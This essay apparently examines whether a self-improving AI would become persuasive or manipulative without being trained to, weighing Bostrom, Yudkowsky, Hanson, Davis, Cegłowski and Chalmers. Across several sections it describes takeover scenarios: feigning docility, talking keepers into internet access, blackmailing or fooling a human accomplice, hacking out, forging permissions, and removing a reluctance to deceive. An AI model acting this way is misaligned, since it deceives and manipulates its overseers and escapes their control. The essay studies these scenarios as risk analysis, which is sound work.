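# Would a self-modifying superintelligent AI become persuasive and manipulative on its own?

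## What the claim says

An old argument in the literature on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) holds that a system able to rewrite itself would not stay weak at anything for long. According to this argument, even a system that began with no social skill would come to persuade and manipulate people, because it could fix that weakness like any other. The conclusion matters because most safeguards around an AI system involve people, who read its output, grant its permissions and can switch it off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, lists manipulation among the things that could help AI systems evade oversight if humans were losing control of them.

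In an invented example, a company builds a system that writes and debugs software better than any human engineer but is very bad at dealing with people. When it has to persuade a sceptical manager, it sends him eleven pages of correct benchmarks, and he loses interest on the first page. The company gives the system write access to its own code so that it can make itself a better programmer. Many versions later, the system needs a permission that only this manager can grant.

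Believers in the argument expect the system's letter to the manager to be a good one this time, for one of two reasons. Its general improvements may have carried over, so that getting better at modelling complicated things also made it better at modelling the manager. Researchers call this transfer. Alternatively, the system may have noticed that its proposals kept failing at the same point and built the missing skill, much as it would write a missing software library. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, uses the term "indirect reach" for abilities that a system lacks now but could build for itself. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of part of his book, explains the idea behind the term, that intellects with quite different strengths could each eventually develop into the others. Sceptics expect the same system to be a superb programmer that still sends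 the manager eleven pages of benchmarks.

### Origins

The mathematician Irving John Good published the core of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He opened the paper by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early. But in a passage quoted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, he wrote that it would be the last invention people need to make only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

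Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine covers *all* intellectual activities, so if persuasion is one of them, such a machine is good at it by definition. Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, which more or less implies that it would be persuasive too. The open question is whether a machine that starts with one strength, such as programming, and improves itself would ever become that broadly capable.

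Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described the starting point in a 1999 mailing-list message, *Re: AI*. He claimed the term "seed AI" as his own and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the new intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it runs out of hardware or becomes clever enough to invent nanotechnology.

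Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, was more guarded. He wrote that a seed AI gains nothing from the design until it has some intelligence to work with, and that human programmers would do nearly all the improving in the early stages. The young system would have to concentrate on small parts of itself, using simple, clear-cut performance measures that its programmers supply. Yudkowsky was not discussing social skill, but the restriction bears on it too. It is much harder to measure whether a conversation has changed someone's mind than whether a sorting routine runs faster, and finding out takes a person.

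Yudkowsky also distinguished weak from strong self-improvement. In weak self-improvement, an improver of constant power works on a growing stock of material, as evolution worked on genes and as human brains, which have hardly changed, have worked on culture. In strong self-improvement, the gains make the improver itself more intelligent. He believed that no natural process works this way, and that the exponential growth of human culture therefore doesn't set a minimum for a seed AI's early rate of development or a maximum for its later rate.

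Engineers now use the term "recursive self-improvement" more loosely. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) defines it as a process in which an AI system takes part in modifying itself, keeps the modifications, and uses the revised system for further work and further improvement. This definition doesn't require each version to be better at producing the next, though that possibility is an attraction of the process. The old argument depends on that stricter condition and on the process running for a long time. Researchers have examined why it might not run that long. For example, Yampolskiy's (2015) survey of self-improving software analyzes the limits that computation itself imposes.

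### What a system changes when it changes itself

Self-modification means an AI system changing its own code, memory, instructions or learned parameters. The term covers three rather different operations: editing the scaffold, changing the weights and designing a successor.

A present-day AI agent consists of a model and a scaffold. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set by training. The scaffold is the ordinary code, tools and instructions that let the model act. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) writes the agent as a pair, S = (W, C), where W is the weights, which stay frozen, and C is the code and scaffolding, which the agent can alter.

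Editing the scaffold changes C but not W. The programmer in the example might add an instruction to find out what a manager is worried about before writing to him, or build a tool that searches his old correspondence. Real systems make similar edits for coding tasks. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, which modifies its own agent code and keeps an archive of the variants. Under the broad definition, even a written note counts as self-modification. In *Re: Seed AI milestones*, however, Yudkowsky distinguished consciously modifying cognitive content from consciously modifying source code, and a note about a difficult manager is a change to content.

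How far scaffold editing can go is in dispute. According to *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, frozen weights plausibly impose a ceiling, and unlimited improvement would require changing the weights or the architecture, as well as the tests that steer the process. The paper also warns that frozen weights are not sufficient evidence that a system will level off, because a system that writes its own tools may keep expanding what it can do.

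Changing the weights alters what the model has learned. The programmer might train on records of ten thousand negotiations. *SIA* (2026) describes a system that uses both scaffold edits and weight updates. It contrasts this with an earlier system, Hyperagents, which makes the scaffold edits more expressive but leaves the weights fixed. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* cites a more literal form of self-modification, a self-referential weight matrix. This is a network that modifies its own weights, including the part that generates later modifications. Its inventors left a dedicated measurement of self-improvement to future work.

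Designing a successor is the operation Good had in mind. The system builds a new model, perhaps with a different architecture and different training data. This operation gives the system the most freedom, but the word "self" fits it worst because the system may leave its own weights and code unchanged.

These distinctions matter when reading the evidence because people call all three "self-improving AI". *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) uses the separate term "recursive self-design" for changes to the agent, its scaffold, tools or prompts, and notes that today's foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which agents run, are often frozen. An agent that rewrites its scaffold can make better use of what its model already knows about people. If the model knows very little about them, a new scaffold has less to draw on, and fixing that probably requires changing the weights.

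### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is changing what people believe or do through communication. Manipulation is the unfair kind, which works by deceiving people, exploiting their weaknesses or hiding its purpose. If the programmer shows the manager a test log proving that a patch closes a security hole, it persuades him honestly. It manipulates him if it falsely tells him that every other department has already signed, waits until he is exhausted to ask, or requests access "for logging" in order to use it for something else.

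*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also treats manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion, one that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and human autonomy. It contrasts this with rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the listener examines it. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), by contrast, reserves "persuasion" for open advocacy and emphasises the secrecy of manipulation, in which the manipulator pursues an undisclosed aim that the user has not agreed to and has no reason to suspect. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation mainly as exploiting vulnerabilities in how people make judgements, often covertly. These differences affect what a study can show. A large shift in readers' opinions is evidence of persuasion in the broad sense, but not necessarily of manipulation, because honest argument may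 have produced all of it.

Some experiments use another AI as the listener instead of a person. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) defines persuasion, deception and coercion between AI agents, and notes that deception requires its own skills, such as spotting what the target cannot check and keeping a false story consistent. A strong programmer might well be good at keeping a story consistent but unable to tell that a manager is annoyed. Fooling a model is at best indirect evidence of being able to fool a person.

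The ability to persuade or manipulate is separate from the inclination to do so. A model that can write a convincing con man into a novel, or explain why an email is a scam, has much of the knowledge that a scam requires. Whether it uses that knowledge on the person it is talking to depends on its goals, training and instructions. Researchers who order a model to manipulate volunteers are therefore measuring ability. To measure inclination, they would have to give it an unrelated task and see whether it manipulates people anyway. A model may also be inclined to manipulate but bad at it, for example if it flatters users without fooling them.

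### Three meanings of "on its own"

The claim that an AI would become persuasive or manipulative on its own may mean that nobody trained it to persuade, that nobody told it to persuade, or that it never practised on people. Evidence for one of these meanings is easily mistaken for evidence for another, as three invented cases show.

Suppose developers train a model only on mathematics and code, and an experimenter then asks it for an essay in favour of a new tax. If the essay makes readers more favourable to the tax, the model has a persuasive skill that nobody trained it to have. But the experimenter asked for the essay, so the result has no bearing on whether the model would try to change anyone's mind unprompted.

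Suppose a company trains a chatbot on users' approval ratings, and it starts flattering lonely users so that they stay longer. The company didn't ask for this and may be appalled, but its training rewarded whatever pleased users, and flattery pleases them. This example shows that an AI can learn to influence people without being told to, but not that it would do so without such a reward.

In the last case, a system argues millions of times with simulated listeners and then convinces the first person it meets. It needed no practice on people, but it had extensive training in persuasion, which somebody set up.

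Two of the meanings have unclear boundaries. A language model learns from human writing, including sermons, sales letters and quarrels, so it has studied many examples of persuasion even if it has never talked to anyone. A self-modifying system might also train itself to persuade. This still counts as "on its own" under the old argument, which predicts that the system will build skills it lacks, as long as no outside party made persuasion the target.

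### The four steps

Taken apart, the claim is a chain:

1. The AI can improve itself, repeatedly and by a large amount.
2. It would choose to.
3. The gains reach social skill.
4. Social skill goes far enough to matter, in that it gets people to do things they would otherwise have refused to do.

The argument works only if all four of its steps hold. For illustration, someone who gives each step an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier steps hold, would give all four together about a 41 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A person can therefore find each step likely and still doubt the conclusion.

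The doubts also differ in kind. Whether an AI can improve itself is mostly an engineering question, while whether it would choose to depends on its motives. The legal scholar Peter Salib disputes the classic assumption that capable, goal-seeking systems will naturally try to improve themselves. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), he argues that their incentives are more complicated. However, developers can order the improvements or run the improvement process themselves, in which case the AI's own wishes matter much less.

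Most of what is distinctive in the claim is in its third step. *Superintelligence 8* summarises Bostrom as listing intelligence amplification and social manipulation as separate "superpowers", so the link between them needs an argument. The fourth step could fail even for a brilliant persuader, if a manager refuses to sign no matter what anyone tells him.

No known experiment tests the whole chain, so the evidence comes from studies of individual steps. The conclusion could also come true without self-modification, if ordinary training by human developers produces a highly persuasive system.

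Even if all four steps hold, they imply only that the system would be *able* to influence people. To be manipulative, it must also be inclined to use unfair means, and none of the steps implies that it would be. Believers usually infer this inclination from the system's goals. They argue that a system whose only goal is to get permission will lie if a lie would work and the truth would not. The strength of that argument depends on whether real systems pursue goals so single-mindedly.

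## The case that self-improvement would extend to persuasion

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that an AI good enough at improving itself can build the abilities it lacks, including empathy and political acumen. In its early stages, a seed AI mainly needs skill at raising a system's intelligence, which presumably goes with mathematics, programming and computer science research. It may therefore roughly fit the common picture of a superintelligent machine as a very clever nerd, but the mature system need not. Bostrom thinks people get this picture from the computers of their own day, which calculated well and followed instructions to the letter but could not recognize emotions, subtext or politics.

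### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom writes that even if we established that an AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do. He instead lists six strategically important tasks and credits a system with a "superpower" if it is good enough at one of them. According to *Superintelligence 8*, he means that the system must far exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation at that task.

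| Superpower | Skills involved | What the system gains |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI programming, research on improving minds | Higher intelligence |
| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities | Distant goals, success against intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Modelling people, rhetoric, manipulation | Human helpers, release from confinement, sway over states and organisations |
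| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Computing power, money, escape, control of infrastructure |
| Technology research | Designing and modelling advanced technologies | Military force, surveillance, space colonisation |
| Economic productivity | Skilled intellectual work of many kinds | Wealth, which buys influence, services and hardware |

"Social manipulation" here includes rhetoric and psychological modelling as well as trickery, so it corresponds roughly to persuasion in the broad sense.

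Intelligence amplification differs from the other five on the list because a system that has it can use it to acquire them. Bostrom would say they are within the system's indirect reach, even if they are outside its direct reach, which covers only what it can already do. The programmer in the earlier example can already fix a compiler, but winning over the sceptical manager is at first only within its indirect reach.

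However, an ability can be within a system's indirect reach and still be a century away. Bostrom puts present human intelligence in the same class as superintelligence on this measure, supposing that humans will eventually be able to create a superintelligence. A superintelligence could acquire such abilities much faster than we could.

Bostrom is also not certain that a system with one superpower would soon have all six. He finds it conceivable that a specialised engineering AI could be brilliant at, say, simulating molecules and designing tiny machines, yet have no skill in anything else. But he also gives a reason to doubt that such a system could do its job without other skills, since it might need to interpret what its users want, foresee how a design will behave in the real world, cope with unexpected faults and procure materials. At least the first of these tasks requires some understanding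 of people.

In Bostrom's takeover scenario, the system acquires social skill early. Human programmers do most of the work at first. The AI then becomes better than they are at AI design, improves itself rapidly and develops the superpowers it didn't already have. It makes covert preparations only after that, and these may include feigning docility and persuading its keepers to give it an internet connection. Bostrom makes almost exactly the claim at issue in a comment on a related scenario, where he says that an AI that can neither persuade nor hack its way out might first have to use intelligence amplification to become proficient at one or the other. In this sequence, the system would do much of its learning before it had free access to people, so it would have to learn mostly from text, simulation and the staff around it.

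He expects such powers because of human history. Human brains have only slightly more faculties than those of other animals, he argues, yet the difference led to farming, hydrogen bombs and space flight, because it let people pass on and accumulate knowledge. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, disputes the inference from more intelligence to more power. In the discussion under that summary, a reader asks why the credit should go to general intelligence rather than to improvements specific to storing and communicating information. If the reader is right, human history is weaker evidence that general ability brings all other abilities with it, but rather good evidence that skill at communication is powerful.

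### The premises

The argument can be set out in three premises and a conclusion:

1. Social skill is a cognitive skill.
2. Cognitive skills can be engineered, and a capable enough AI could engineer them in itself.
3. Influence over people helps with almost any goal.
4. A capable self-improver would therefore build the skill of influencing people.

The first premise is partly a matter of definition. Persuading someone is a mental task that involves working out what the person believes, wants and fears, and choosing words accordingly. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) define artificial superintelligence as AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. (Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky founded.) Like Good's and Bostrom's definitions, theirs more or less implies that the machine would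 be persuasive.

Only evidence can settle how much of a persuader's success comes from this mental work. The manager might sign for a colleague he has known for twenty years, even if her letter is bad, and refuse a stranger whose letter is excellent. Reputation, rank, familiarity and the ability to return a favour all persuade people, and none of them is a cognitive skill. A clever system could acquire some of them, for example by earning money and hiring people to speak for it. Others may take years to acquire or require a body. The premise is therefore safest when applied to choosing what to say.

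The second premise is entirely empirical, and Bostrom supports it with a list of advantages that software has over brains. An engineer can change one parameter in a program and see what happens, which is very hard to do in living tissue. Software can be copied exactly, so a system could test a modification on a copy and discard the copy if the modification went wrong. Digital minds could also swap memories as files, so a large population of copies could share every hour what each had learned in the previous hour.

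Bostrom also argues that ordinary human talents depend on specialised neural circuitry as well as general processing power. He cites some people with autism, who have striking difficulty with social cognition but function well in other areas, and people with congenital amusia, who cannot recognise simple tunes but have otherwise normal minds. He expects an artificial mind to gain greatly from comparable circuitry for programming or business strategy, where humans have to rely on clumsy general-purpose thinking.

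If social skill depends on a specialised module, an engineer might be able to build that module, and so might a machine as good as an engineer. But the evidence for such a module also counts against the idea that the system's general improvements would carry over to social skill. Someone who accepts Bostrom's picture of the mind should expect the programmer to stay bad at letters until it deliberately works on them. The argument then depends heavily on the system having a reason to do that work, which the third premise is meant to supply.

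### Why influence would be worth having

Bostrom calls a subgoal convergent if achieving it would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals. Staying in operation is a standard example, since a system that has been switched off can't pursue anything. Gaining resources and becoming more intelligent are others. Almost every convergent subgoal depends on somebody's decision as long as people own the computers, pay for the electricity and decide which systems to retrain or shut down. Influence over those people would therefore help systems with very different final goals, such as proving theorems or selling shoes.

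A system may also need only modest influence over people. Bostrom describes a scenario, due to Yudkowsky, in which an AI designs proteins, orders the matching DNA from commercial laboratories, and needs someone to receive vials and mix them. It can pay, blackmail or fool this person, using skills that Bostrom says people demonstrate every day all over the world. He thinks a single pliable accomplice would probably be enough to complete the AI's preparations. If so, the system needs only the persuasive skill of a competent con artist and the patience to keep looking for someone gullible.

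AI-box role-plays, in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to talk another into releasing it, are weak evidence for this part of the case, though people sometimes cite them. They are anecdotes about humans persuading humans.

The premise is mostly conceptual, since it follows from the fact that people control things a system would find useful. But it doesn't establish that a system would choose persuasion over other ways of getting them. Bostrom's own list includes hacking as an alternative. A confined AI might talk its way out, or it might escape through a security hole without speaking to anyone. For a system that started as a programmer, hacking is much closer to what it already does. If it needs the manager's permission, it could learn to write him a better letter or could forge the permission in the database. Which is easier is an empirical question that depends on how good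 the company's security is and how stubborn the manager is. Improving computer security could thus make persuasion more attractive to such a system.

### Whether the system would act on the reason

The step from the three premises to the conclusion also assumes that the system notices what would help its goals and changes itself accordingly. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, defends this assumption. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that today's AIs cannot remake themselves as they please, because these AIs understand their weights no better than people understand their own neurons. They expect this to change if AIs keep getting smarter. An AI might learn to read and edit its weights, or work out how to build a more comprehensible kind of AI that can understand itself. Yudkowsky and Soares write that once AIs can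 improve themselves, the AIs probably will, because being smarter helps with any goal.

Salib directly challenges that last step by arguing that an AI might have good reason not to rewrite itself. Even if the step holds, it concerns becoming smarter in general, and an AI that wants to be smarter might spend all its effort on mathematics. The argument for self-improvement extends to persuasion only if we also assume that the system regards its social clumsiness as a flaw. That is reasonable to assume if its proposals keep failing because nobody reads them, but the system may never encounter the problem if its developers approve whatever it asks for.

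According to the supplement, an AI will fix whatever it currently considers a flaw. Yudkowsky and Soares use this point against the hope that a smarter AI would also become kinder. In their view, a serial killer who became more intelligent and disciplined would probably be more dangerous, and an AI that doesn't care about human welfare has no reason to make itself care. Similarly, a system that values only getting its permission will treat a reluctance to deceive as an obstacle and remove it if it can. By the same logic, a system that values honesty would treat a tendency to deceive as the flaw, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't find this very reassuring. Even if engineers instilled scraps of vaguely humane goals, they write, an AI that reflected on itself might decide it preferred other goals and undo that progress in an afternoon. Whether a self-improving AI is willing to cheat therefore depends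 on the values it starts with and whether it keeps them after examining them.

A footnote in the supplement describes an informal test from the summer of 2025, in which Yudkowsky and Soares asked the free version of ChatGPT how it would like to be different. The reply listed better memory across conversations and a better grasp of ambiguity and emotion in real time, including what people leave unsaid. Yudkowsky and Soares give no weight to this apparent request for social skill, since language models will also claim to be hungry. They are right to be cautious, because a chatbot trained on human writing and trained to be helpful would probably give such an answer whether or not it had any preference about its own design.

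In the book's introduction, Yudkowsky and Soares make a more general argument about prediction, distinguishing hard calls from easy ones. Nobody can calculate the path of each molecule when an ice cube falls into hot water, but anyone can predict that the cube will melt. They apply the distinction to what would happen to humanity if someone built a superintelligence. A believer could extend it to persuasion by arguing that we can't foresee which modification would teach the programmer to write a good letter, but that nearly every path ends with one. We know from thermodynamics that nearly all the ice's paths lead to the same place, but we have no comparably well-tested theory showing that this is true of the paths a self-modifying system might take.

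### How hard social skill is to improve

Since indirect reach has no time limit, the practical force of the argument depends on speed. Bostrom offers a formula for it:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort put into improving the system, weighted by quality, so an hour of a first-rate engineer's work counts for more than an hour of a poor one's. It comes from the system itself, the project building it, and the rest of the world. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort a given improvement requires. Bostrom calls the formula only qualitative until someone specifies how to measure its quantities.

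The formula matters most after what Bostrom calls the crossover, the point at which the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else combined. From then on, each gain in capability adds to the effort that produces the next gain. If the system supplies all the effort and recalcitrance stays constant, its capability grows exponentially. In a second example, recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to capability. A system that took 18 months to double before the crossover then takes 7.5 months for the next doubling, and within 17.9 months of the crossover it is a thousand times as capable. Bostrom presents both cases as illustrations and concedes that the actual shape of the recalcitrance curve is not well known. Before his book, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky had already debated online, in late 2008, whether generally intelligent AIs would be able to improve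 their own capabilities.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* objects that Bostrom uses "intelligence" in three senses: the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans can do, a quantity measurable on a single scale, and skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. The formula relies on the second sense, because it has only one term for intelligence. If social skill is part of that quantity, it rises whenever the quantity does, so anyone using the formula has assumed what believers and sceptics disagree about. The formula would be more informative if each skill had its own recalcitrance.

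Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system has a coding skill of 10 and almost no social skill, and that its optimization power equals its coding skill. Coding has a recalcitrance of 2, and social skill, which is ten times harder to improve, has a recalcitrance of 20. If the system works on social skill from the start, it gains 10 ÷ 20, or half a point, per round of improvement and needs 100 rounds to gain 50 points.

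Now suppose the system spends the first six rounds on coding. Each round increases its coding skill by half, so the skill grows from 10 to about 114. When the system then turns to social skill, it gains about 5.7 points per round (114 ÷ 20) and collects its 50 points in nine rounds. The whole process takes 15 rounds instead of 100. Intelligence amplification is special because getting better at improving things first makes it practical to work on a skill that is hard to improve.

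The result depends on the assumption that better programming always speeds up social learning. Suppose instead that the system can learn only by finding out whether real people have changed their minds, and that this limits it to 10 units of useful effort per round, however good its programming becomes. It then gains half a point per round, so the 50 points take 100 rounds. Improving its coding first would add six rounds without making the learning any faster.

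How hard it is to improve an AI's social skill may depend on what is being improved. For a machine of roughly human ability, Bostrom distinguishes between improving its algorithms, its content (what it knows) and its hardware. He thinks it is hard to predict how difficult improving the algorithms would be, but content could be very easy to add. He imagines a system that understands what it reads only as well as a ten-year-old does, but reads so fast that it masters the Library of Congress within a few weeks. Such a library contains a great deal about how people flatter, bargain and change their minds. However, language models start out by learning from such writing, so they may already have made much of this gain by the time they start to improve themselves.

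More hardware would let the system run more copies, which might ease the limit in the second version of the example, where one copy writing to one manager learns slowly. A hundred thousand copies, each talking to a different customer and sharing what they learn, could gather more experience of people in a day than a salesman does in his life. But somebody would have to deploy those copies, and each would have to find out whether its customer was persuaded or only wanted to end the conversation. The argument is therefore stronger for a system already in wide use than for the classic scenario of a machine improving itself in a sealed laboratory, where it has no customers to learn from.

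### When social skill comes first

Strategic and social skills could also come first and lead to greater intelligence. Bostrom mentions that a system skilled at strategy might get human programmers to focus on amplifying its intelligence, and he names strategizing and social manipulation as a combination from which a system could obtain all the other superpowers. In his formula, such a system increases the contributions of the project and the rest of the world while its own contribution stays small, so it may be a mediocre programmer as long as good programmers want to work on it.

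Suppose a second system at the same company writes poor code but is very pleasant to work with. It remembers the engineers' birthdays and explains its failures in a way that leads them to blame themselves. When the budget is tight, the managers cancel the other project and give this one more computers and twenty more engineers. A year later, the added engineers and computers have made it good at writing code too, although it has never modified itself.

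This route avoids the hardest part of the original argument, because the system doesn't have to build social skill out of programming skill. It also requires less motive. Bostrom expects people to put more effort into a project that looks promising, so a likeable system could attract that effort without planning to. But this route starts with a system that already has social skill, so it doesn't explain how a machine without any would acquire it. People also control the pace for longer, because the system gets better only as fast as its engineers can improve it, at least until it can do their work itself.

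## The objection that intelligence is not one ability

The computer scientist Ernest Davis thinks it is a serious flaw that Bostrom's formula has a single term for intelligence. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), his review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, he writes that Bostrom treats intelligence as a potentially infinite quantity with a well-defined value on one dimension. Davis expects Bostrom to answer that this is only a simplification, but he thinks the argument depends heavily on it, and that without it there is much less reason to expect a quick step from human to superhuman intelligence.

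Davis grants that some quantities associated with intelligence, such as processing speed and memory size, fit on one dimension. However, nobody knows how they relate to intelligence, and they don't seem to explain much of the difference between people. Bostrom compares a superintelligence facing humans to a human facing a mouse. Davis doubts that more intelligence always brings more power, and asks what would follow if the superintelligence were more like an elephant facing a mouse.

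He also complains that Bostrom's scenarios put almost no limit on what the machine can do "just by virtue of its superintelligence". In a very short time it develops technological skills, social skills and the ability to manipulate people psychologically, all far beyond anything that existed before. If intelligence is not one quantity, each of these abilities needs its own explanation.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015) that Davis attributes stronger claims to Bostrom than Bostrom makes. Bostrom never says that intelligence can be infinite or that it brings omnipotence, and he describes his equations as illustrations. He also says that one could represent a mind's abilities as a many-dimensional surface instead of a single number.

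MIRI is mostly right about what Bostrom wrote, although Davis acknowledges in a footnote that physics would set some bound on intelligence. But Davis anticipated the reply that treating intelligence as a single dimension is a simplification. To answer his objection, someone has to state the argument without that simplification.

### Thousands of separate skills

The economist Robin Hanson, who had debated Yudkowsky in 2008, raised a similar objection after reading Bostrom's book. He wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that "intelligence" just means an ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks. Evolution has filled the human brain with well-honed modules, he argued, and most tasks use many of them. A machine that performs well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules too, so there is "no one place to improve it". He compared Bostrom's readers to someone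 in the year 1000 who hears that industry is coming and imagines a blacksmith forging an industry for himself.

In another discussion on Overcoming Bias, a commenter disputes Hanson's comparison of a general theory of intelligence to a general theory of "betterness". The commenter agrees that no single mechanism could produce a better cup of tea, car and girlfriend, but argues that there could well be mechanisms that support all kinds of intelligent behaviour, and that improving those would improve intelligence in general.

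Hanson accepts that machines will eventually be better than people at nearly all mental tasks, presumably including persuasion. He doubts that a single project with a tiny share of the world's resources could reach that level within weeks, while everyone else is also trying to write better software. He says teams that find an improvement usually sell access to it. The company's programmer might therefore learn to write a good letter because its developers bought a letter-writing module from a firm with ten years' experience in sales software, with self-modification contributing little. Hanson was still sceptical in *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (2023), a podcast with Richard Hanania, where he argued that firms are already superintelligences of a kind and improve only slowly.

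*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* develops the objection into a dilemma, using the three senses of "intelligence" that it finds in Bostrom's book. It rates how likely two of Bostrom's outcomes would be under each sense:

| If intelligence means | Quick take-off | All six superpowers |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all human cognitive abilities | Highly unlikely | Highly likely |
| One measurable quantity | Likely | Highly unlikely |
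| Skill at prediction and planning | Unclear | Highly unlikely |

If intelligence means having all human cognitive abilities, an intelligent machine has the superpowers by definition, but there is no single variable to put into a growth equation, because many distinct abilities would each need to be adjusted correctly and kept in balance. If intelligence is one quantity, the equation works, but a machine might have a great deal of that quantity, pass every IQ test, and still be useless at building better AIs. Skill at prediction and planning may help with social manipulation, but the essay argues that manipulation clearly requires much more.

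The essay admits that its ratings are vague and subjective, and it defends some better than others. For example, it barely explains why a machine with a large amount of one general quantity would be highly unlikely to gain the superpowers, even though a general quantity should also help the machine deal with people.

A commenter under the essay calls the single quantity irrelevant, since an AI could improve on several variables at once. This seems right, and the earlier example used separate numbers for coding and social skill. The commenter also cites the writer Tim Ferriss, who used a few general habits, such as "learning to learn", to learn languages, invest and write bestsellers. Another reader suspects survivorship bias, because many people try such methods and we hear mainly from those who succeed.

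### Brain surgery, data and childhood

In *The Idea That Eats Smart People*, a talk to web developers, Maciej Cegłowski (2016) parodies Bostrom's scenario with a robot built to tell jokes. Its designers go home for the weekend, and the robot keeps "optimizing the part of itself that's good at optimizing". On Monday it greets them with a joke so funny that they die laughing. Making people laugh is a social skill, so the parody is quite close to the claim about persuasion. One of Cegłowski's many objections is that even a genius can't talk an unwilling cat into a cat carrier. Three others concern how an AI would improve.

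His argument from brain surgery is that he can't point to the part of his brain that is good at neurosurgery, operate on it, and repeat the procedure until he is the greatest neurosurgeon of all time. Brains are too interconnected for that, and he thought the evidence suggested the same about AI. Yet a rapid take-off requires some feature that the system can optimise repeatedly to get better at self-improvement.

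This argument has held up poorly for agents and somewhat better for the models inside them. An agent's scaffold is a separable part, and systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine edit theirs. The model's weights are still a tangle, as Yudkowsky and Soares concede. But engineers can make a network better at a task without finding the part responsible for it. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce errors, which works even if nobody knows what any particular weight does. A neurosurgeon has no comparable way to improve his own brain, and he can't test an operation on a copy first, as engineers can with a network.

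Cegłowski and Hanson both reject a sudden take-off, but their views of the mind have different implications for persuasion. If everything in a mind is connected, as Cegłowski suggests, a change made to improve programming will probably also affect how the system deals with people, for better or worse. This is a difficulty for anyone who doubts that self-improvement would reach social skill. If the mind consists of separate modules, as Hanson suggests, better coding could leave social skill unchanged.

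Cegłowski argued that the AI successes of 2016 came from training relatively simple neural networks on huge amounts of data, not from algorithms that rewrote themselves. He saw no way to improve the trained networks "short of retraining on even more data". This account of progress has held up fairly well. Today's language models are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text, though better architectures and training methods also contributed.

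But Cegłowski's exception for retraining is important because an AI can take part in retraining. SIA, described earlier, updates weights as well as its scaffold. Systems can also generate their own data. In 2017 the AI laboratory DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which became superhuman at the board game Go by playing only against itself. However, Go has rules that determine who won, which conversations usually lack.

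If data drives progress, ordinary training might make an AI persuasive before it rewrites itself. Cegłowski's argument therefore counts more against the old argument's claim that self-modification would make AI persuasive than against the prediction that AI will be persuasive.

His argument from childhood is that intelligent creatures start out helpless and need years among other people to develop. The first AI would have only humans to interact with, he says, so it would have to grow up at a human pace. He adds that more intelligent animals take longer to develop, and that we might have to look after an immature AI for decades.

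The argument was wrong about how long an AI would take to become useful. Language models learn from the written record of people's experience, in training runs that typically last weeks or months rather than decades. But reading about people is different from dealing with them. If a system can learn something only from people's reactions, it still can't learn it faster than people react.

Davis wrote that running faster only saves time. MIRI replied that a mind a million times faster than ours could do about 2,700 years of intellectual work in a day. MIRI offers this as an advantage of speed, but if the manager takes a day to answer his letters, such a mind would wait the equivalent of 2,700 years to find out whether its letter had worked. MIRI concedes a similar point about physics. If a discovery requires a giant particle accelerator, building it may take longer than the thinking.

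### Chalmers's version without "intelligence"

Four years before Bostrom's book, the philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument in *The Singularity* (2010), replacing a single measure of intelligence with two capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, which means that an increase in G comes with at least a proportional increase in the ability to create systems with G. H is any capacity we care about that is correlated with G. In his example, G is programming ability and H is some specific reasoning ability. For the claim about persuasion, H would be skill at influencing people.

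He makes this precise with a third quantity, G′, the highest level of G that a system can give to something it creates. The argument then has two premises:

1. We can create systems with more G than we have, and among the systems descended from them, G′ rises at least in proportion to G.
2. Among those descendants, G "loosely tracks" H. For every level of H, there is a level of G above which every system has at least that much H.

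It follows that G will rise far beyond human levels and H will rise with it, unless a "defeater" such as a disaster or a lack of motivation stops systems from using their capacities.

Suppose we build a system that is 10 per cent better at programming than we are. By the first premise, it is also at least 10 per cent better at creating programmers, so it can build a successor at least 10 per cent better than itself, and each successor can do the same. After *n* generations, programming ability is at least 1.1ⁿ times ours, which exceeds 100 times ours at the 49th generation. Chalmers considers a case in which a hundredfold gain in another skill, H, requires a thousandfold gain in G, which here is programming. That would take 73 generations at this rate, so even a skill that lags well behind programming eventually improves a hundredfold.

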